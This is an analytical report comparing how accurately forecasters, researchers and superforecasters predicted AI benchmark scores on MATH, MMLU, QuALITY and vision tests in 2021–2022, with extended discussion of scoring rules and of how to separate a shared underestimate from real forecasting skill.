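# Who forecast AI benchmarks better in 2021–2022? Shared underestimation and relative skill

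## The benchmarks, the forecasters and how forecasts are scored

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare AI systems. In 2021 and 2022, several groups forecast the best scores that systems would reach on a handful of benchmarks. Some forecasters competed for prize money, some were AI researchers, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of them underestimated the best scores on tests of competition mathematics and general knowledge.

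Some groups missed by much less than others, but it is unclear what that shows. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, domain experts gave the actual outcomes of four AI questions an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Yet the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which included questions on climate and weapons. The experts may have known something about AI that the superforecasters did not, or they may simply have expected more of AI across the board. Expecting more makes forecasts more accurate whenever progress turns out to be fast, even if the forecaster has no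 insight into which benchmarks will improve.

A recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), says that machine-learning researchers improved by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. It cites Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, but the comparison there is looser than the review suggests, because the experts' poor first-year "forecasts" were remarks from hallway conversations, while their second-year forecasts were formal numerical predictions.

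### MATH, MMLU and QuALITY

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the MATH test, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics contests. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the system must count the different pairs he could pick. (There are seven: one pair of yellows and six pairs of mixed colours.) The system has to produce an answer instead of choosing from a list, so guessing adds almost nothing to the score. The best model in the paper, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with extra training on mathematics, scored 6.9%, which was still the record in August 2021, when the first of the forecasting contests opened. The researchers also gave 20 of the problems to a few university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics scored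 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

The same paper gave forecasters reason to expect slow progress. Larger models did only slightly better than small ones, and on that trend a model would have needed about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to reach 40%. GPT-3, the largest model in the comparison, had 1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that progress would take new algorithms, not just bigger models.

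*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which tests breadth with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Many of the questions come from practice papers for real exams. An easy one asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100 (the answer is 76). Harder ones ask which blood vessel a surgeon damaged during a thyroid operation, or whether a man who planted explosives in his own driveway owes damages to an injured salesman. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, based partly on their own educated guesses.

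The starting point is less clear for MMLU than for MATH. GPT-3 scored 43.9% after seeing a few sample questions, and a smaller model called UnifiedQA scored 48.9%. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) also lists a score of 53.9% for a version of GPT-3 with additional training. The blog Planned Obsolescence uses 44% as the 2021 baseline, which makes the later rise about ten points larger than it would be from 53.9%.

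*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a multiple-choice reading test. Paid writers read stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote questions about them. One question, on a science-fiction story, asks for a character's greatest fear, and the correct option is being lost and alone. To find the questions that require careful reading, the team gave other people 45 seconds to search the text for the answer. Most of these people failed on about half of the 6,737 questions. The best model scored 55.4% and human readers 93.5%. The test was released in December 2021, after the first contest had closed, so the only forecasts on it in this report come from the XPT.

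Scores rose quickly, with GPT-4 reaching 86.4% on MMLU in 2023. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 model had passed 90% on both MMLU and MATH, and in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 97.3% for its R1 model on a 500-problem subset of MATH. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, scores on QuALITY were also well above what XPT participants had expected. All three tests are now saturated, which means the best systems score too close to the ceiling for the tests to distinguish between them. The tests still work very well for judging old forecasts, because the results are known.

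Each question had its own rules for what counted as a record. For MATH, a system could train on anything except the test set and could write out its working, but an industry laboratory or a published paper had to report the score. Steinhardt, who had commissioned the forecasts, would settle doubtful cases. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, and readers argued in the comments under *AI forecasting two years in* over whether this counted. Running code makes many contest problems far easier, because a program can try a thousand cases.

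### Who made the forecasts

Six groups or individuals supply the forecasts. They differ in when they forecast and how far ahead, as well as in who they were.

| Group | When they forecast | Target dates | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contestants | August–September 2021; a second round closed on 14 August 2022 | 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 | In 2021, a $5,000 prize pool per question, shared out by accuracy |
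| Samotsvety group | Before July 2022 | 2026 (MATH only) | A fee of about $2,500 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | 17 July 2022 | 30 June 2023; also 2024 for MATH | No prize; a public forecast under his own name |
| Metaculus crowd | Continuous; the main comparison uses 17 July 2022 | 30 June of 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Points and a public track record |
| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 2024 and 2030 | Payment for accuracy and for persuading others |
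| XPT domain experts | June–October 2022 | 2024 and 2030 | The same |

Hypermind is a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Not all of its contestants had earned the title of superforecaster in a tournament, so "contestants" is a safer term than "superforecasters", which several accounts use, including Planned Obsolescence. Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley who helped create MATH and MMLU, commissioned the Hypermind contest. He also hired Samotsvety, a small team with a strong forecasting record and an interest in AI, to make a separate forecast.

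His own forecast came a year later, from a one-hour exercise with his research group. He had looked at the Metaculus figures before he finished, and moved his MATH numbers up slightly towards them. The two forecasts are not independent, so their close agreement is weak evidence that either was right. Metaculus is a public forecasting site that combines its users' predictions into a single distribution, and it publishes more than one such combination. The July 2022 comparison uses the "community prediction", while Open Philanthropy's study of the site's record on AI questions uses a proprietary aggregate called the "Metaculus prediction".

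The XPT was larger, with 169 participants. The research team of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose work made superforecasting known, issued its call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, and promised questions on AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate, and everyone forecast again individually.

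The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* lists bonuses for persuasive written arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say. Despite these bonuses, neither side had materially changed the other's views on the tournament's central threats after four months of discussion, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

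Published accounts give the sizes of the two groups as 89 and 80 but disagree about which was which. "Domain experts" on an AI question means the participants whose subject was AI, so the relevant group is much smaller than the total. The experts were also not a random sample of their professions. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader notes that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, and another that 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. That movement takes a strong interest in risks from AI. People in it may well have expected faster AI progress than the typical AI researcher did, in which case the experts' results are weaker evidence about expertise in general.

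The dates in the table matter as much as the forecasters, because a smaller miss in 2022 than in 2021 may reflect only an easier question. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, a model that scored 67.6% on MMLU. On 30 June, the target date of the first Hypermind forecasts, Google's Minerva raised the record on MATH to 50.3%. Contestants in 2021 had to foresee that jump from a base of 6.9%. Steinhardt already knew of it when he wrote in July 2022, and he was forecasting less than a year ahead. The first XPT forecasts were made both before and after the announcement, and the final ones, mostly from October, followed it.

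### How to score a forecast

Most of these forecasters gave a probability distribution over the scores that the best system might reach, rather than a single number. Such a distribution can be written as a list of percentiles. For MATH in June 2023, Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* put the 10th percentile at 55%, the 33rd at 66%, the median at 73%, the 80th at 84% and the 90th at 90%. The median is the score that he thought the result was equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

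Once the result is known, it falls at some percentile of the forecaster's distribution. The record on the target date was 69.6%, a little over halfway between Steinhardt's 33rd percentile and his median. He puts it at his 41st percentile, meaning that he had given about a 41% chance to a result that low or lower. A percentile above 50 means that the forecaster's median was too low, and one in the high nineties means that the forecaster had nearly ruled out a result that high.

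The percentile of the outcome depends on the width of the distribution as well as its centre. Suppose two people both forecast a bell curve centred on 60%, one with a standard deviation of 5 points and the other with 20. If the result is 70%, it lands at about the 98th percentile of the first forecast and about the 69th of the second. This complicates the percentiles for Hypermind, whose website limited how wide a distribution contestants could enter on some questions.

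Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five occurs, and over many questions about one result in ten lies above her 90th percentile. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, and the records here are very short. The two results for 2023 fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts, which could reflect good calibration or luck. The same advances in language models also tend to raise both MATH and MMLU scores, so the two results are not independent.

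A single forecast can still get a score. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

S = ln(p)

A perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores below 0. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, domain experts in the XPT had assigned a probability of 21.4% to the eventual MATH result, and superforecasters had assigned 9.3%. The experts' score is ln(0.214) = −1.54 and the superforecasters' is ln(0.093) = −2.38, so the experts scored 0.83 higher. The gap depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a drop from 2% to 1% lowers the score as much as a drop from 50% to 25%. For a full distribution over possible results, the height of the curve at the actual result replaces the probability.

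The log score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks an event has a 20% chance and reports 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × ln(0.2) + 0.8 × ln(0.8) = −0.50. If she reports 5% instead, it falls to −0.64. Reporting more than 20% also lowers her expected score.

The experts' advantage of 0.83 on MATH could come from a lean (a habit of forecasting faster progress on everything), from discrimination (the ability to tell fast-moving tests from slow ones), or from greater spread, since a wide distribution leaves more probability for surprises. Telling these explanations apart requires several questions, preferably including some on which progress was slow.

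## What subtracting a shared error leaves behind

When all the groups underestimate progress on a benchmark, they share part of the error. Subtracting that part leaves the differences between groups. With only one question, however, we can't tell whether a difference reflects a group's general tendency to forecast high or low, or its ability to distinguish benchmarks that will advance quickly from those that won't.

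Count an error as the forecast minus the result, so that a forecast that was too low has a negative error. A group's error on a question then splits into three pieces:

error = shared error + lean + remainder

The shared error is the average error of all the groups on a question. The lean is how far a group's forecasts are above or below the other groups' forecasts, on average across all the questions. The remainder is what is left of the group's error after subtracting the other two, and it varies with both the group and the question. If one group knew that MATH scores would rise faster than MMLU scores and the others did not, that knowledge would show up in the remainder.

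Suppose three groups forecast scores of 40%, 50% and 60% on a test, and the best system reaches 90%. Their errors are −50, −40 and −30. Subtracting the shared error of −40 leaves −10, 0 and +10, which keeps the groups in the same order and just as far apart. If the best system had reached only 70%, the errors would have been −30, −20 and −10, and subtracting the shared error of −20 would also have left −10, 0 and +10. The remainders therefore don't depend on the result. The +10 means only that the third group expected a higher score on this test than the others did, perhaps because it knew something about the test or perhaps because it expected higher scores on every test. The 0 doesn't mean that the middle group was right, since its forecast was 40 points too low in the first case.

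The shared part can be very large. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compares seven AI models as forecasters of yes/no questions. In its main panel, 85.2% of the variation in scores comes from the question and 0.5% from the model. The 0.5% is a rough estimate because there are only seven models, but the choice of questions can easily hide small differences between forecasters.

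### Subtracting each group's own average

Separating lean from discrimination takes a second subtraction, this time of each group's own average error over several questions. It rests on a standard identity:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

The shared error and the lean both shift a group's average error, so consistent underestimation appears in the first term. The second term measures how much the errors vary from one question to the next. A group that knows which benchmarks will improve fastest can keep this term small even if all its forecasts are too low.

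In a hypothetical example, the best scores on four benchmarks rise by 50, 40, 30 and 20 points. Forecaster F predicts a gain of 20 points on each, and forecaster D predicts gains of 30, 20, 10 and 0.

| | Actual gain | F's forecast | F's error | D's forecast | D's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 50 | 20 | −30 | 30 | −20 |
| Benchmark 2 | 40 | 20 | −20 | 20 | −20 |
| Benchmark 3 | 30 | 20 | −10 | 10 | −20 |
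| Benchmark 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| (Average error)² | | | 225 | | 400 |
| Variance of the errors | | | 125 | | 0 |
| Mean squared error | | | 350 | | 400 |

Neither forecaster was too high on any test. F had the lower mean squared error and came closer on two of the four tests, while D came closer on one. But F's forecasts didn't identify which test would move fastest, whereas D got the order and the differences between tests exactly right and was 20 points too low on every test. Adding just 1.3 points to each of D's forecasts would have given D the lower mean squared error. The best uniform correction to F's forecasts, adding 15 points to each, would still leave a mean squared error of 125, while adding 20 points to each of D's would leave no error.

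Subtracting only the shared error hides this. Averaged across the two forecasters, the errors on the four tests are −25, −20, −15 and −10. Subtracting these averages leaves F with −5, 0, +5 and +10, and D with +5, 0, −5 and −10. F's remaining errors average +2.5 and D's average −2.5, so F still appears to have anticipated more of the progress.

F's variance of 125 is also the variance of the four gains themselves. Anyone who predicts the same gain for every test gets that figure, whether the predicted gain is 20 points or 90. Predicting equal gains is sensible for a forecaster who doesn't know the order, because guessing wrong can increase the variance. If D had predicted the same four numbers in reverse order, the variance would have been 500. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes the same trade-off for yes/no questions. Each departure from the historical frequency risks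 a larger error, and the departures improve the forecasts overall only if they line up with the results. If they tend to point the wrong way, MacKay advises forecasting the historical frequency instead.

The variance of a forecaster's errors measures something slightly different from discrimination. A forecaster who predicts gains of 26, 24, 22 and 20 also has the order right, but her errors have a variance of 80 because she expected the gains to differ much less than they did. With real benchmarks, the comparison also has to use gains instead of scores. MMLU started far above MATH, so predicting that it would have the higher score a year later took no insight.

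### Which questions could reveal discrimination

Yes/no questions show why it matters that some outcomes go each way. The usual score for them is the Brier score, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, define as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. MacKay breaks the average score over many questions into three parts:

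Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened, so it is the same for everybody who answered the same questions. Calculating the other two parts requires sorting the forecasts into bins, such as one for all forecasts near 30%. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty that grows as the share of events that happened in each bin gets further from the forecast probability. Resolution, which corresponds to discrimination, is large when the share of events that happened differs a lot between bins, because the forecaster has then distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

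Now suppose every event happened. The share that happened is then 100% in every bin, so resolution is zero for every forecaster, however much they knew. Only the reliability penalty remains, and it is smallest for whoever gave the highest probabilities. So if every question asks whether a record will pass some level, and every record does, the group most inclined to expect fast progress is likely to score best.

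Forecasts of the scores themselves can reveal more, even if all of them are too low, provided the size of the error differs clearly between tests. If the groups' average forecast is 5 points too low on one test and 50 points too low on another, a group that forecast a higher score than the others on the second test but not on the first saw something the others missed. If the average forecast is 20 points too low on every test, it already has the differences between the tests right, and no group could have predicted those differences better.

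Benchmarks with slow progress are especially useful, because a tendency to predict fast progress makes forecasts worse on them. The 2021 and 2022 contests included a few questions about such benchmarks. If a group forecast both fast and slow benchmarks well, this tendency can't explain its success.

Three or four questions are still very few. A person guessing at random puts three tests in the right order one time in six, and four tests one time in 24. One bad miss can also decide how forecasters rank. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, an essay by a participant in online forecasting contests, describes a small set of questions on which its author beat the crowd on most of the unlikely events but did badly on a question of middling probability. That question accounted for most of the variation in performance across the set.

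A shared error in probability forecasts is better measured in log-odds than in percentage points, because a constant shift in log-odds can't push a probability below 0 or above 1. The XPT figures for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are enough to calculate the error this way.

### Ceilings and wide distributions

No system can score above 100% on a benchmark, which limits how far forecasters who expect fast progress can overshoot. If the best system ends at 97%, a forecast can be at most 3 points too high but as much as 97 points too low. Someone who knows nothing about the tests and predicts 95% for all of them will look very accurate once the tests are saturated.

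Very high forecasts do score poorly for earlier target dates. On MATH, a forecast of 95% for June 2022 would have been 44.7 points too high, a slightly larger error than forecasting no progress.

The ceiling also makes it easy to get the order of the gains right. If MATH and MMLU both end near 100%, MATH gains far more because it started lower. A forecaster who says 95% for every test predicts gains of about 88 points on MATH and 51 on MMLU, and so gets the order right without any insight into either test. One way around both problems is to ask when a test will reach, say, 80%, because a predicted date can be too early as well as too late.

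A forecaster can also score better by giving a wider spread. The two people in the earlier example both centred their bell curves on 60%, with standard deviations of 5 and 20 points. If the result is 90%, the log score is about −20.5 for the narrow forecast and −5.0 for the wide one, even though neither person expected faster progress or knew more about the test. The wide forecast wins whenever the result is more than about 8.6 points above or below 60%. It can even beat a narrow forecast with a better centre, since a narrow curve centred on 70% would score only −10.5 for the same 90% result.

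A forecaster who knows how little she knows should give a wide distribution, even though it scores worse than a narrow one when the result is close to her median. At exactly 60%, for example, the narrow forecast scores −2.5 and the wide one −3.9. But knowing how little one knows is a different skill from knowing about AI. Comparing only the groups' medians removes the effect of spread, while comparing the probabilities they gave to the actual result, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for the XPT, leaves it in.

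### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) offers a more formal way to break down accuracy. In its introductory example, a researcher flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Without any information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first flip says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her forecasts vary with the outcome, and this is information. A second forecaster also sees the first flip but wrongly believes that the coin comes up heads 60% of the time. He says 60% or 0%, which averages 30% instead of 25%, so he has a bias. A third sees an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first flip. Her forecasts are also 50% or 0%, but they are unrelated to the outcome, so their variation is noise.

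In the full model, a hidden quantity Z* stands for everything that bears on an event, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster goes by her own reading of the evidence, Z. The three components are:

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Bias in this sense includes both the shared error and the lean, and information is close to discrimination. The formula for mean squared error has no separate term for noise, which adds to the variance of the errors. A group might therefore have a high variance because its members lacked information or because they were erratic, and this simpler formula doesn't separate the two.

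Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world events that ran from 2011 to 2015. Superforecasters had more information than untrained individuals (0.60 against 0.32, where 1 is omniscience) and less noise (0.28 against 1.02). Lower noise improved on the untrained group's Brier score by 23.5%, compared with 15.0% for lower bias and 8.1% for more information. A superforecaster's record may therefore owe a good deal to low noise, which helps on any subject but is of limited use for predicting which AI benchmark scores will rise fastest.

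The AI forecasts fall far short of what this model needs. The comparisons in the Good Judgment Project used between 87 and 191 yes/no questions, and a typical group had 50 or more forecasters on each question. Satopää and colleagues worded all the outcomes so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and about one question in five ended in a change. An analysis of AI benchmarks would likewise need individual forecasts on dozens of questions, worded so that "yes" always meant fast progress, including a fair number with slow outcomes. Splitting one forecast into ten questions, such as whether MATH scores will pass 10%, 20% and so on, would not help much, because one result settles them all.

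The model also assumes that the events are independent, given the forecasters' general levels of bias, information and noise. This assumption roughly held in the Good Judgment Project, where forecasts of different events had an average correlation of only 0.12. Satopää and colleagues warn that it can fail badly for economic indicators, which may all reflect one underlying process, and that such questions reduce the effective sample size. AI benchmarks have the same problem. If a group's errors on any two tests have a correlation of 0.8, four tests provide about as much information about its average error as 1.2 independent tests would, and forty tests provide hardly any more.

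Published group medians also partly obscure how good the individual forecasters are. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Medians probably work much the same way, so the median of 80 superforecasters should be less noisy than the median of a much smaller group of AI experts, even if the individuals in the two groups are equally good.

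### Adjusting for difficult questions

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's running test of how well AI systems predict real events. It originally ranked forecasters by their average score. This works only if everyone answers the same questions, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, and on ForecastBench new models arrive all the time and get new questions. The institute therefore introduced a difficulty-adjusted score, for which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

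adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench takes the Brier score of the market's own forecast as the difficulty. For other questions, it estimates the difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a question effect, a forecaster effect and a remainder, and finds the effects that best fit all the scores. This is the same split as the one into shared error, lean and remainder, but applied to scores instead of errors.

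Adjusting for a question's difficulty does not change the comparison between two forecasters who both answered it, because the difficulty cancels, as Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the ForecastBench data. *Beyond Brier*, a self-published preprint, extends this to a whole leaderboard, where adding a constant for each question changes all the scores but not the order if everyone has answered every question. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts were asked the same AI questions, so adjusting for difficulty would not change the gap between them.

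The adjustment could be more useful for comparing the Hypermind contestants of 2021 with Steinhardt in 2022, who forecast different questions over different time spans. MacKay thinks there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events. The adjustment attempts to make such a comparison fair, but it needs some forecasters who answered questions from both sets. Without them, a good score could reflect either easy questions or a good forecaster. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings become less certain as the overlap shrinks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, had no questions in common with the superforecasters on the leaderboard, so they could be compared only indirectly, through other models.

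Among the AI forecasts, the Metaculus crowd, which forecast continuously, comes closest to such a link, but the link is weak because the crowd's knowledge and membership changed over time. ForecastBench also scored only yes/no questions, so the forecasts of benchmark scores would first have to be converted into probabilities of exceeding some threshold.

Even with plenty of overlap, the correction can be too strong. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score on a question rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two-thirds of a unit. Subtracting the full difficulty therefore makes people who happened to get hard questions look better than they are. *An IRT forecasting model* instead uses a method from the statistics of school exams to estimate each forecaster's expertise and each event's difficulty jointly, on a common scale. This method also requires many forecasters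 and many events.

### Is a correct lean a kind of knowledge?

One might object that this gives too little credit to the groups that predicted faster progress. The main thing to know about AI in 2021 was how quickly it would advance, and a group that expected rapid progress was right about that. It seems odd to give it less credit than a group that could put four benchmarks in order but expected almost no progress on any of them. Anyone planning around the unadjusted forecasts would have been better off with F's than with D's.

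A forecast's usefulness depends on how close it comes to the outcome, whatever the reason. But people also use rankings of forecasters to decide whom to trust next time, and for that purpose it matters how many separate things a group got right.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an example from US politics in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A forecaster in 2023 is predicting the events of 2025, and each side seems equally likely to win the presidential election. The forecaster could pick a winner and make every other forecast as if that result were certain. Half the time, this fails completely. The other half, one correct guess produces excellent results on many questions, and the strategy is far more likely to top a ranking than honest probabilities would be.

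The pace of AI progress connects benchmark questions in a similar way, though less completely. As a rough illustration, suppose a group is equally likely to have real insight, in which case its judgements are right 90% of the time, or to be guessing, in which case they are right 50% of the time. One correct judgement raises the probability of insight from 50% to 64%, and four independent correct judgements raise it to 91%. But if four benchmark forecasts all came out well because of a single correct view about the pace of AI, the probability is only 64%, and it would be the same with forty benchmarks.

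A group's correct lean towards fast progress is therefore evidence of knowledge, but only one piece of evidence. It is weaker evidence if the group would have leaned that way anyway, for example because its organisers recruited people who already worried about powerful AI. It would be stronger if the group had given specific reasons in advance that turned out to be right, or if the same people had also expected slow progress in another technology that then stalled.

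## The 2021 Hypermind contest: three benchmarks beat the forecast and one fell short

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind in which people forecast the best scores on four benchmarks. By June 2022, scores had risen faster than the contestants expected on three benchmarks and more slowly on the fourth.

Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, and the other two were computer vision tests. Something Something v2 has short videos of people doing simple things with everyday objects, such as pushing something from left to right, and the system has to name the action. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs of ten kinds of things, including cats, ships and trucks. Modern systems recognise these easily, so the contest used an adversarial version, in which an attacker changes each picture very slightly to make the system misclassify it. The score is the share of pictures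 the system still gets right. Steinhardt treated this as a measure of safety, whereas the other three benchmarks measure capabilities.

The $5,000 for each benchmark covered all four target dates. Two more questions, on the computing power that different countries and organisations would use, brought the total to $30,000. Only $3,000 of this was for the 2022 results, and $12,000 was for the 2025 results. Hypermind typically pays forecasters by a proper scoring rule. Splitting a fixed pool weakens the rule's incentive a little, since paying one contestant more leaves less for the others. It also gives contestants no reason to explain good forecasts to each other, and the question pages had very little discussion.

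### The results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The forecasts are the contestants' combined point estimates. The results on MATH and MMLU also fell outside the 90% intervals of the contestants' distributions. According to Planned Obsolescence, the contestants had thought even a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. The two vision results were some way from the centre of the distributions, but the contestants had considered such scores possible.

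If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, two or more results would have fallen outside their intervals about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU scores tend to rise together, which makes two misses more likely than that and therefore weaker evidence of poor calibration.

Whether the contestants expected MATH to gain more than MMLU depends on which starting score is used for MMLU. They forecast a rise of 5.8 points on MATH, from 6.9%. Their MMLU forecast was a rise of 8.2 points from a starting score of 48.9%, but only 3.2 points from one of 53.9%. MATH rose by 43.4 points and MMLU by between 14 and 19, so the contestants may have had the order right, but they greatly underestimated how much more MATH would gain.

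### One shift for all four questions

Suppose the contestants had expected faster progress on every benchmark, by the same amount in log-odds. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. For MATH, the forecast of 12.7% becomes −1.93 and the result of 50.3% becomes 0.01, so a shift of +1.94 would have made the forecast correct.

| Benchmark | Shift needed | Forecast after a shift of 0.12 | Forecast after a shift of 0.58 | Result |
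|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +1.94 | 14.1% | 20.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | +0.44 | 60.0% | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | +0.12 | 75.3% | 82.9% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | −0.18 | 72.8% | 81.0% | 66.6% |

A shift of 0.12 towards faster progress would have made the video forecast exactly right. It would also have brought the MMLU forecast 2.9 points closer to the result and the MATH forecast 1.4 points closer, but moved the adversarial CIFAR-10 forecast 2.4 points further away. A forecaster who made this small adjustment would have beaten the contestants on three of the four questions without knowing anything about the tests.

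Shifting all the forecasts up by more than 0.24 in log-odds makes the video forecast worse, because the overshoot becomes larger than the original miss. The shift that minimises the mean squared error in log-odds is 0.58, the average of the four shifts needed. It improves two forecasts and makes the other two worse, putting adversarial CIFAR-10 at 81.0%, more than 14 points too high. Correcting MATH completely would have taken a shift of 1.94, which would have meant forecasting 90% on MMLU, 95% on the videos and 94% on adversarial CIFAR-10, all within a year.

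Of the contestants' mean squared error of 1.00, 0.34 came from their average error and 0.66 from variance in the errors across questions. Even the best uniform correction would therefore have removed only about a third of the total. Forecasters were too cautious about AI on average, as in the usual account of the contest, but most of their error came from not knowing that MATH would behave so differently from the other three benchmarks. MATH alone accounts for 94% of the total squared error.

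The log-odds scale is also only a convention. On MMLU, for example, random guessing would score 25%, and rescaling so that guessing counts as zero raises the shift needed from 0.44 to 0.56, which changes little here.

Steinhardt interpreted the results as showing that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety slowly, which he called somewhat worrying. The results can be divided just as well into language and vision. The two language benchmarks needed an average shift of 1.19, while the two vision benchmarks needed small shifts in opposite directions that almost cancelled out. Someone who had expected a surge in language models and nothing special elsewhere would have done very well on all four questions, without any view about safety. Four results are too few to decide between these explanations, and the safety explanation rests on a single benchmark, where the result fell short of the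 forecast by less than four points.

### A difference of one day

Google released Minerva's MATH result on the day the forecasts came due, and Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. *AI forecasting two years in* notes that the record before Minerva was about 7%. If Google had waited until 1 July, the contestants' forecast of 12.7% would therefore have been too high.

With that one change, two benchmarks would have beaten the forecast and two would have fallen short. The average shift needed would have been −0.07 instead of +0.58, so the contestants would have looked almost unbiased. Any ranking of forecasters on the 2022 MATH question would also have been reversed, since those who expected the least progress would have come closest.

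The delay would have changed the score, but it would hardly have shown that the contestants were right. They had forecast a record of 21% on MATH for June 2023, and once Minerva existed, no plausible delay would have made that forecast accurate. The episode mainly shows how little a single target date can reveal. When a record jumps from 7% to 50% in one announcement, the same forecast will look either much too low or a little too high, depending on whether the target date falls after or before the announcement.

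### Other forecasters expected even less

The contestants did badly, but the other people who recorded their views in this period expected even slower progress. When the forecasts came in, Steinhardt, for example, described the median 2025 forecast for MATH, 52%, as a big update. He had expected the test to stay hard for some time, and he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. The MMLU forecasts also showed faster progress than he would have expected. But he assumed that the forecasters were right, and he raised his expectations for the next four years.

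Planned Obsolescence concludes that Steinhardt did worse than the contestants in 2021. That is clear enough, but nobody can say how much worse because he never gave a number of his own. There is less evidence for his claim that the typical machine-learning researcher would have been even further off. He considered himself somewhat more bullish than his colleagues (some of his students said much more bullish), and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do, but none of these researchers had registered a forecast.

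Eli Lifland registered forecasts on all four benchmarks, which makes his a rare check on discrimination. Steinhardt called him a superforecaster. Lifland disclaims the title in its official sense, though he had a strong record on several forecasting sites. He expected slower progress than the crowd did on all four benchmarks. He was right to differ in that direction on adversarial CIFAR-10 but wrong on the other three, which is the pattern a uniform lean towards slow progress would produce.

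The size of Lifland's disagreements with the crowd doesn't suggest a hidden ability to tell the benchmarks apart either. For 2025, he was much more pessimistic than the crowd about MATH, which he thought extremely challenging, and less dramatically so about MMLU. He therefore departed furthest from the crowd on MATH, where predicting slower progress was most wrong. Steinhardt judged the actual 2022 MATH result to be even more of an outlier for Lifland than for the contestants as a whole. Steinhardt had illustrated this with the chart for another question, but Lifland replied that the correct chart was not really more flattering and called his own forecast quite poor.

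Even so, Lifland finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 contest, slightly above the middle. Combining forecasts cancels much of the error in individual ones, so a person can be further off than the crowd's combined forecast on most questions and still beat half its members. The overall ranking may also reflect the questions on computing power, so it is weak evidence of his skill on the benchmarks.

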